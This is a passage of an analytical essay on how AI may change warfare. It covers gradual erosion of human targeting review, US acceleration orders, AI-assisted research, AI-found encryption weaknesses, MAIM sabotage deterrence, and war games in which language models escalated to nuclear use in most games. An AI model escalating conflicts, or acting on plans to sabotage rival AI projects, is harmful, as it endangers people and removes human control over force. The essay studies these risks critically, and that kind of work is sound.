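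The theory raises an ethical concern because it implies that a weapon that can kill without anyone's approval faces low barriers to adoption, while the headquarters of the future faces high ones. Horowitz observed that an autonomous version of the Reaper, a large American drone, would differ from the remotely piloted one only in its software. Once such software works well enough, a force that already has small guided drones could let them pick their own targets with little extra money or reorganisation.

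### Does civilian caution carry over to war?

The best-known argument for slow adoption concerns civilian life. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, even if the technology improves very fast. Electric power hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

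Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their future, for example whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. The company Epic sold hospitals a more complicated tool for detecting sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis.

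They excluded military AI, which they said involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics. Their reasoning about other technologies suggests how much this exclusion matters. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it. Regulators and courts can also punish a careless airline or hospital. When targeting software makes a mistake, the victims are usually foreigners, and a force that waits for better software may lose more of its own soldiers. The pressures that make civilian institutions careful are therefore weaker in war, and some of them encourage haste instead.

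Scott Alexander and his colleagues dispute the civilian argument too. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that people start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They also name the military as one of the three adopters that matter most, and note that the Pentagon signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year before such contracts appear in their scenario.

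Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that having access to AI is different from relying on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for routine jobs such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The same distinction applies to the Pentagon's contracts, which do not show how officers use the models.

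For armed forces, however, the point about aggressive adopters is persuasive, because a cautious army, unlike a cautious hospital, may have to fight a reckless counterpart. Soldiers also bypass their own institutions. Ukrainian troops coordinated operations on WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, and according to Kreps, the government did not ban Telegram on official devices until September 2024, more than two and a half years into the full-scale war.

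The two camps agree about the near future. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they wrote that AI would spread fairly gradually until it could match or exceed the best people at virtually everything people can do. They thought it might still be too unreliable in 2029 for settings that demand very high assurance. But Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have proved wrong if AI that capable were in use within a decade, and they say in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

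The joint statement assumed that AI would not work by itself for long periods before reaching that level. That assumption is already out of date, because by spring 2026 models could complete software tasks that take an expert hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

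Gradual adoption still looks most likely for headquarters, and for most forces in peacetime. It looks much less likely for cheap weapons in a war where both sides jam each other's radios. Morgan and colleagues' steady path may be right on average but describe neither case well.

### How small steps can remove human judgement

Morgan and colleagues expected a steady pace to allow "cautious analysis" of how to keep people in control. This assumes that someone will notice when control is at stake. The main objection is that an army could take a series of small, sensible steps and end up with machines deciding what to attack, though nobody had chosen that outcome. There may be no moment when an algorithm stops being a helper and starts replacing judgement, although Horowitz said in his interview that people worry about that moment.

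Suppose an army uses drones to attack enemy rocket launchers. At first, analysts watch all the video themselves and an officer approves every attack. The army then makes four changes (the numbers are invented):

1. It buys software that flags possible launchers, about 300 a day. The software finds more of them than tired analysts did, and the analysts gradually stop watching the rest of the video.
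2. The officers have time to consider only 100 targets a day, so the software ranks them by importance and certainty. Nobody looks at the other 200.
3. Launchers drive away soon after firing, so the software estimates how long each will stay and gives the officer a countdown, often of two minutes. If the officer doesn't answer, the drone turns back. Officers approve 98% of the targets they review.
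4. Jamming often cuts the link before the officer can answer. Since officers nearly always say yes, the army lets the drone attack a highly ranked target if it loses contact.

Each change looks reasonable compared with the one before. The last seems to affect only the two targets in every hundred that an officer would have refused. But unlike in the original arrangement, the software finds the target and judges it worth attacking, and the drone destroys it without any person's approval.

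The approval rate is also poor evidence for the fourth step. The army weakened human review before taking the approval rate as proof that review is unnecessary. The ranking gives officers the clearest cases, and the countdown leaves them little time to find a reason to refuse. With an hour and a good map, they might have rejected many more than 2%.

The enemy controls how often the exception applies. If jamming cuts one link in ten, about ten of the 100 attacks a day go ahead without approval. If the enemy buys better jammers and cuts seven in ten, the number rises to about 70, even though the army's policy hasn't changed.

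Someone does have to authorise the fourth step, which would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one under the Pentagon's definitions. But the first three steps don't change the weapon's category, and by then the officers have already lost much of their influence over what the army attacks. Rules that apply only to autonomous weapons would take effect too late to protect that influence.

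The sequence is hypothetical, but parts of it already exist. Maven flags targets, and drones in Ukraine continue an attack after losing contact, though normally on a target that a pilot has marked.

Armed forces can also lower their standards openly and quickly. On 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas attacked Israel, an Israeli military spokesperson said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". People made that decision about how to fight, and slower progress in AI would not have delayed it.

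### When can an army correct its course?

An army can test small changes one at a time and undo any that go wrong, which it can't do with a sudden change. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about civilian AI. They say a system will have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone lets it make important decisions. Horowitz similarly expects people to get better at using a technology over time. He can imagine AI making nuclear early warning more dangerous when it is new and safer once people understand its limits.

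He also thinks people should ask how the job was done before AI, and how well. In the example, the tired analysts may have mistaken farm lorries for launchers. If the flagging software makes fewer such mistakes, rejecting it because it might lead to something worse would cause avoidable deaths.

But experience does not necessarily make people more careful, because a system's good record encourages them to stop checking it. Horowitz gave the example of air crashes in which pilots trusted the autopilot despite other signs that something was wrong. He recommended training and clear procedures, which a steady pace of development allows but does not guarantee.

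An army can correct small steps only if it compares each new arrangement with the original as well as with the previous one. It could regularly give analysts a random sample of targets to assess without a time limit and without seeing the software's ranking. The sample should include low-ranked targets and video in which the software flagged nothing, or the analysts will not find what it misses.

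The army also needs good records. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation record the time, the model version, the thresholds used and the supporting evidence. She would also give several units the same information in exercises and compare their responses. Her riskier proposal is to let a high-confidence identification authorise immediate action and send less certain ones to a person. This would make practice more consistent between allies, but it would also remove human review when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification.

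Somebody must have the authority to reverse a change. A senior officer should have to approve any change to which targets people see or how long they have to consider them, even if the weapon's official category stays the same. Permission to attack without a communications link should expire unless that officer renews it, and renewal should depend on how often links fail. The army must also keep enough analysts who can work without the software, or it won't be able to stop using it.

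These checks take time and skilled people. Suppose the share of wrong targets has doubled from 2% to 4%. In a sample of 500, reviewers who can establish what each target really was would expect to find about 20 errors instead of 10, a difference that chance would seldom produce. At half an hour per target, the review would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. The developers of Ukraine's Delta system have delivered updates in days, so the army could be using different software by the time the reviewer finished. Twelve people could do the work in three days, but in a war their commander would probably assign them to look for launchers instead.

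## What would a rapid take-off do to armed forces?

In a rapid take-off, AI capability and military use would grow faster than institutions can adapt. An army that struggles to check its software when AI develops steadily would struggle much more. A rapid take-off could happen in two ways. Armed forces could rush to adopt existing AI, which takes money and orders but no new invention, or AI could speed up AI research until the leading state has abilities that its rivals cannot match. The United States has begun to adopt AI faster. AI companies give conflicting accounts of how much their models speed up research, but even a mistaken belief that a rival is about to pull ahead could start a war.

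### Orders to go faster

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum and blamed earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy". It requires agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and addresses most of the barriers that have kept military adoption gradual.

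| Barrier | What the order requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Slow procurement | Quicker purchase of the newest models from several companies | 3 October |
| Scarce secure computing | A plan for high-security AI computing centres and a test range | 3 September |
| Data held by separate agencies | Shared exchanges of data and models | 3 October |
| Untrained staff | A national security curriculum on AI | 3 October |
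| No standard way to test AI | Standard testing methods, submitted for review | 3 October |
| Outdated weapons policy | A new version of the directive on autonomy in weapons | 3 September |

The order of these deadlines is odd. The Pentagon had to revise its policy on autonomous weapons a month before officials had to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods were due on the same day as the new purchasing procedures, so agencies could have started buying models faster before they knew how to test them.

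Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismisses the order's assurances about civil liberties as lip service.

The order's safeguards require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and keep commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. But the order defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A weapon that attacks by itself while a person watches could meet that standard. On a loose reading, a weapon whose operators fix the software only after it has hit the wrong target could also meet it.

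The order also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially alter it without the government's approval. A company that disliked how the military used its model could still decline a new contract, as Google did with Maven, but it could not switch the model off during a war. There is a good democratic argument for this rule, since voters did not elect the company, but it removes one of the few outside checks on a military that is rushing.

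On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, which would spread drones and robots across all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have powers like those of a military service and would both buy weapons and use them. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of a plan to triple spending on autonomous warfare.

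*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that lists the next steps in setting up the command. Project Agincourt was to send the services instructions on careers in robotics by 4 December. It must discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, and the Pentagon must nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. A first working version of the command is due by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass one.

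The new careers may matter more than the money. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, an innovation spreads slowly when it threatens the officers with the highest status. Robotics specialists with their own path to promotion depend less on the goodwill of pilots or tank commanders, and they have good reason to push for adoption.

A Pentagon release, which Newsroom America reposted as *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), calls the command the fastest peacetime operational shift in modern military history. That shift hasn't happened yet. The $74 billion is only a request, and the command has no permanent commander and no law establishing it. If it opens on time, it will have taken a year, whereas the order to make Maven a permanent program took almost nine.

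Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an open letter that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), however, they will measure success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a solution that troops can use in large numbers. Unless someone also counts wrong targets, ambitious officers will conclude that speed matters more than precision.

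It is harder to tell whether China is accelerating too, because its armed forces disclose much less about their orders and budgets. *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, a spring 2025 article by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, reports that Chinese military analysts thought DeepSeek's models could already perform many military functions. It also warns of a feedback loop in which Chinese progress leads the United States to spend more, which intensifies competition. But the analysts' claim is weak evidence of what Chinese forces have in service, and it predates the American measures of 2026.

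Trump's order cites foreign progress as a reason for haste. It asserts that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, but offers no evidence. It also directs the intelligence agencies to give priority to finding out how foreign countries use and govern AI. Unlike the well-documented American side of the race, the Chinese side is partly an assumption, but an assumption is enough to start a race.

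### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI that then helps even more, could produce new abilities, whereas hurried adoption can only spread existing ones. If self-improvement ran fast enough, one country's small lead over another could become very large.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement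 a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

The two companies' figures conflict less than they seem to, because automating part of a job speeds up the whole job by surprisingly little. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate this. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster than people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

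1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly. People would still need 74% of the original time, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A company might not notice that speedup in a year when it also bought more computers. If AI did 50% of the work, research could go at most 2 times as fast, and at 90%, at most 10 times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when AI takes over the last parts of the job.

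The formula is only a rough guide here. Claude led the work under supervision and did not do it alone, and a share of tasks may not equal the same share of time. Large experiments also need computing power, and AI does not increase the supply just by thinking of more experiments. On the other hand, AI may do useful work that nobody would have had time for, which the formula leaves out.

Kavukcuoglu's remark deserves less weight than his company's report, because it came without a measurement. It may also mean that something changed in a few weeks. Anthropic's trend is more worrying than its level. The share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and it could pass a half soon unless the remaining work is much harder to automate. Sarma and colleagues write that if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, governments should revise any plan that assumes general AI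 is far off. They want the companies to agree on a standard way to measure the share, because outsiders can only guess at it and no company wants to be the first to publish unflattering numbers.

The effect on rival states depends mainly on how far ahead the leader gets. If two countries start level and one does research at 1.35 times the other's speed, the faster one will be about four months ahead after a year. At ten times the speed, it will be nine years ahead. A four-month lead would hardly affect a war, but a nine-year lead would be like an army of 2026 fighting one of 2017, with the difference mostly in software.

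Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND considered what such a lead might provide in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). One of the five problems is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate. The others are a broader shift in power between countries, help for amateurs who want to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. Mitre and Predd do not predict that general AI will arrive soon, but they argue that governments cannot rule it out. They also argue that the race could destabilise the world even if nobody wins it, because leaders act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve.

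A lead in AI research would not automatically bring a military advantage. Drones still have to be built in factories, however brilliant the design, and an AI-run command system still has to be connected to old equipment. The exceptions are abilities that consist almost entirely of software and knowledge, such as breaking into networks and breaking codes.

### A military capability that nobody ordered

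In 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. Armed forces depend on it as much as banks do. A state that could break its enemy's encryption might read orders before enemy troops had acted on them.

The first public sign was modest and affected no system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described two improved attacks that its researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other targeted AES, a very widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds, but it worked only on a version with fewer rounds than the real one.

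On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries, which affected "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). One of the agencies was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It urged the operators of classified and military networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers.

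Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. But they have moved up the date for replacing their own encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

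Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, agrees, but adds that the AI companies believe they plausibly could crack it with enough computing power. If they are right, turning a mathematical result into a weapon would depend largely on money.

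The case shows that a sudden military advantage can arise without recursive self-improvement or a military program, since the companies were testing general models before release. It is hard to say how sudden the discovery was, because the companies have kept the dates secret and Anthropic's July results gave some warning. According to VandeHei, the companies had been discussing the problem with the government since the summer and were making much faster progress than they had expected.

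Two companies made discoveries of this kind independently within months of each other, and a third might too. This is also mild evidence against a lead that rivals cannot match. However, the companies have not revealed whether they found the same weaknesses. Both are also American, with similar models and very large budgets, so their discoveries do not show that a Chinese laboratory is equally close.

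In this case, slow adoption becomes a danger to the defender. An attacker needs one method of breaking encryption and enough computers, while an armed force has to replace the encryption in radios, satellites and weapons that may be decades old. An enemy can also record messages now and decrypt them later. Institutions that adopt AI weapons cautiously may be just as cautious about replacing their encryption.

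The government's reaction is still disputed. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them complied. By 8 December the NSA was rejecting such reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a halt and proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks a halt would be unwise and would fail anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

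### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

The cryptography findings came by accident from ordinary testing, but a state might also seek an overwhelming lead deliberately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known proposal for deterring states from doing so. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. They define superintelligence as AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

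The argument begins with the country that is behind. If its rival builds superintelligence, the rival may be able to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system and put everyone in danger. Either outcome threatens the survival of the country that is behind, so that country has a strong reason to stop the project. It also has the means, because training a very large model requires large, visible data centres that use a lot of electricity.

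A country facing a rival's bid for AI dominance could start by spying, then secretly sabotage the training, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If both sides know this, neither should expect such a bid to succeed, so neither should try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes the relationship between the great powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let others see enough to calm their fears. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to make countries less dependent on foreign chip factories.

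The proposal rightly takes the weaker side's fear into account. A plan for one country to race ahead depends on its nuclear-armed rival not trying to stop it.

But the comparison with the Cold War is shaky, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable act, while MAIM threatens an attack before the other side has hurt anyone. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions the analogy. The closer precedent is a strike on another country's nuclear program. States have carried out such strikes, but generally against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

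A threat of sabotage also needs a clear trigger, and AI research doesn't provide one. It is unclear whether a rival should spy, sabotage or bomb when AI leads 26% of a company's research, or even 50%. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. The encryption findings stayed out of public view for months, which suggests that important advances can be invisible from outside. A government would therefore risk either waiting too long for proof or acting on suspicion and bombing a company that was only improving a chatbot.

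Sabotaging a rival's AI development might not work. The rival could prepare by spreading its computing across many sites, putting it underground or hiding it. Destroying the building where a model was trained would not destroy stolen copies of it. If AI research came to depend more on ideas and less on enormous training runs, saboteurs would have fewer worthwhile targets. Even a strike that delayed the rival by only six months could bring retaliation.

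Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that deterrence has always worked with some ambiguity, and that a rival need not be sure of an attack to fear one. That is a fair answer to the complaint about triggers, but the ambiguity that may deter a leader tempted to race may also persuade a frightened one to strike early. Leaders' fear depends largely on whether they expect a rapid take-off, so confident public predictions of one add to the danger.

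### How could machines escalate a crisis?

Automated forces might take away the time to think that leaders have had so far in this account. Suppose two countries have drones patrolling either side of a disputed border, and each side's software is allowed to return fire.

1. One drone drifts across the border because of a faulty navigation signal.
2. The other side's defence system classifies it as an attacker and shoots it down.
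3. Nearby drones detect the shot and attack the launcher.
4. Software on the other side interprets this as the start of an offensive and fires at the base that sent them.

Each reaction follows rules that someone approved, but no one intended a battle. The officers who could explain the faulty signal learn of it only when the base is already burning.

Fast machines are most dangerous when they also tend to respond with more force than they received. If each side responds with *r* times the force of the attack it has just suffered, then after *n* responses the force is *r* to the power *n* times what it was at the start. With *r* = 1.2, twenty responses multiply it by about 38. If each response takes six hours, the escalation lasts five days, long enough for leaders to telephone each other. If each takes ten seconds, it lasts three minutes and 20 seconds. With *r* = 0.8, the same twenty responses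 reduce the force to about 1% of its original level, and speed does no harm.

Financial markets have shown a milder version of this problem. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down steeply within minutes, before they largely recovered. Stock exchanges could respond by introducing pauses in trading, but in a war there is no equivalent authority that both sides obey.

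Researchers have started to use war games between language models to study whether AI would answer with more force. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

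At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, usually a smaller battlefield weapon. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often provoked a counter-threat than a retreat. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline, which is worrying if armed forces want AI mainly for its speed.

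The 95% figure comes from 20 of 21 games. With a random sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%, and this sample was not random, because Payne wrote the scenarios and the list of options. He also built in accidents that took some actions further than the model had chosen. The models had no information about real consequences, newer models have since replaced them, and no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. When a model plays the leader of a threatened nuclear power, its choices may imitate thrillers and strategy books more than they show how it would advise a general.

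No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, so the results matter more for models that advise commanders. Staff officers already use language models to summarise reports, and a tired commander with ten minutes to decide may ask one for options. If every option it lists is an escalation, the commander may never consider backing down, despite being formally in control.

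### Which duties become urgent?

Morgan and colleagues argued that rapid development would require quick action against the most extreme risks. They are right, but not every ethical question is equally urgent. States must work out how to stop an automated exchange between nuclear powers before one happens, whereas they can settle who should compensate the victims of a faulty drone after it has crashed.

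The most pressing duty is therefore to leave a person enough time to halt such an exchange, even if this brings some military disadvantage. States also have a duty not to treat a rival's research as an armed attack, however frightening the forecasts. Companies that discover a weakness in systems the public relies on have a duty to warn the people who can repair it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, without showing attackers how to exploit it. The duty of precaution also becomes more demanding, because when a force buys thousands of robots at once, a flaw missed through poor testing can cause the same mistake in all of them.

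Haste can still produce bad rules. If officials revise a weapons policy before they agree on how to test AI, it may contain standards that nobody can check. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders cannot correct mistakes in rules they have never seen. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models far more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He calls the government's response to the encryption findings smart and proactive, and it may well be.

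Officials can also write rules hastily and then revise them slowly. Trump's order requires an annual review of the weapons directive. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to guide decisions if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

The encryption warning suggests that governments can act quickly and well if the preparation has been done in advance. The NSA could tell military networks to switch immediately because tested replacements already existed. Cryptographers had spent years designing post-quantum algorithms and trying to break one another's proposals, and the US standards agency had published the first finished standards in 2024, before anyone knew of these particular weaknesses. No equivalent set of tested rules exists for autonomous weapons. If a take-off began tomorrow, governments would have to write those rules during the emergency, relying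 mainly on advice from the armed forces that wanted the weapons.

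## What would an AI winter leave behind?

An AI winter would seem to give governments time they would not have in a rapid take-off. Morgan and colleagues thought a winter would leave the ethical questions of war largely unchanged, because people would still control the fighting. Earlier winters only partly support this view. The most ambitious military AI program of the 1980s never produced the robot attack vehicles its planners had suggested were possible. But in 1991, while AI was out of favour, the US Army let its Patriot missile system fire automatically in combat for the first time, and in 2003 Patriot missiles killed three airmen from their own side.

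### How does a winter happen?

A winter usually follows a real success on a small problem. Researchers promise that the same method will solve bigger ones, and funders pay for the attempt. When the results fall short, the funders withdraw and the researchers move to other work. The optimism is as old as the field. In 1955 its founders proposed that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement in one summer, according to The National Interest's *Are We Due for an AI Winter?*

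Success on small problems is misleading because the number of possible situations grows quickly with the size of the problem. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) gives the example of early programs that could move wooden blocks around a table but could not move cargo around a freight yard. If ten yes-or-no facts describe the table, a program faces at most 1,024 situations. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion, and describing a freight yard takes far more than thirty.

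Politics can also bring on a winter. The main American funder of early AI was the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In 1970, when the Vietnam War had made many Americans distrust the military, Congress told the Pentagon to pay only for research with a direct military use. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the Pentagon kept its stricter policies. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He demanded milestones and cut funding for speech recognition when it missed its targets. Basic research fell from about 60% of the computing office's budget in the early 1970s to 42% in 1980.

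### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Optimism returned with expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. In 1982 Japan announced a national project to build intelligent computers, which made Americans afraid of falling behind. DARPA sent Congress its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. According to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, the plan meant the United States might launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions.

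DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research over the next ten years. Its plan named three initial applications: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. DARPA also commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the program, which gave them unusual access to the people involved. It later withdrew its support, so they did not have to please those people.

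DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle did what its contract required. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built it and tested it near Denver. In November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour along a road, against a target of 10, and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 kilometres an hour. A review panel visited the next day. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, objected that the engineers spent much of their time "shopping" for existing techniques that would get the vehicle through its next demonstration. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would be an easy target. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

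The pilot's assistant produced some useful components but never became the electronic crew member its planners had imagined. The naval project did much better. By 1987 one of its expert systems could do in 90 minutes planning work that had taken the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours, and the Navy used it routinely to monitor which ships were ready for duty.

The difference probably lies in the tasks. A fleet's readiness depends on a limited number of facts that the Navy already records, while a camera on a road may see almost anything. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon concluded in 1991 that no single vision system could handle every kind of road. The Navy also helped by testing early versions in its own headquarters and on an aircraft carrier, though secrecy made development harder. The university researchers who developed the carrier's system had no security clearances, so the Navy removed the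 classified data from each version before returning it, and the researchers had to improve the system using made-up data.

At the end of 1985 Congress ordered cuts to Pentagon research that cost DARPA $47.5 million, according to Salisbury, and a law to balance the federal budget soon brought further cuts. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, an AI sceptic, took over DARPA's computing office. He thought AI was possible in principle but said that pursuing it with existing methods was like rowing to the moon. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell by about a third in two years, from $47 million to less than $31 million.

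A lot of the program's work survived. Speech recognition met or exceeded the program's goals, and parallel computers, which split a task among many processors, found practical uses. DARPA estimated that the program had helped about 100 people earn doctorates by 1988. DART, the transport-planning software that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War, came from the same effort. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART repaid everything the program had spent on AI, but they do not show the calculation.

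Even the cancelled vehicle had successors. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the project with the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving. Carnegie Mellon kept building vehicles, and one based on an army truck reached 62 miles per hour on the highway using neural networks. The Strategic Computing Initiative had largely dismissed this method, which now underlies the vision software in drones.

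This history supports part of Morgan and colleagues' argument. The autonomous attack vehicles of the 1983 plan did not arrive, so armies did not have to decide when to let them fire.

### Automatic weapons that needed little AI

Other weapons became automatic during the same decades using methods that owed little to AI research. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects American warships from missiles, searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats by itself. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the Navy tested it at sea in 1977, during the first AI winter. The Navy first installed it on a ship in 1980. Aegis, which entered service in 1983, connects a much larger radar to a ship's missiles and can also fire automatically. By the early 1990s, Israel had the Harpy, a drone that attacks radars.

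Engineers could write fixed rules for these weapons, because a fast object heading for a ship and a radar signal of a certain type are both easy to define. The weapons didn't need software that could interpret a scene or learn from examples, so cuts to AI research did little to delay them.

Patriot, an air defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984, shows the risk of reusing automation designed for other conditions. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept enormous risks. Patriot works much lower, where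 it is easier to mistake one object for another.

The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage every step of the defence, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses. According to Hawley, the Army became complacent, staffed its crews with less experienced people and gave them less training.

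### The deaths of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board.

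The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The software's definition of a radar-seeking missile was very broad because it covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. The crew had also learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado changed course.

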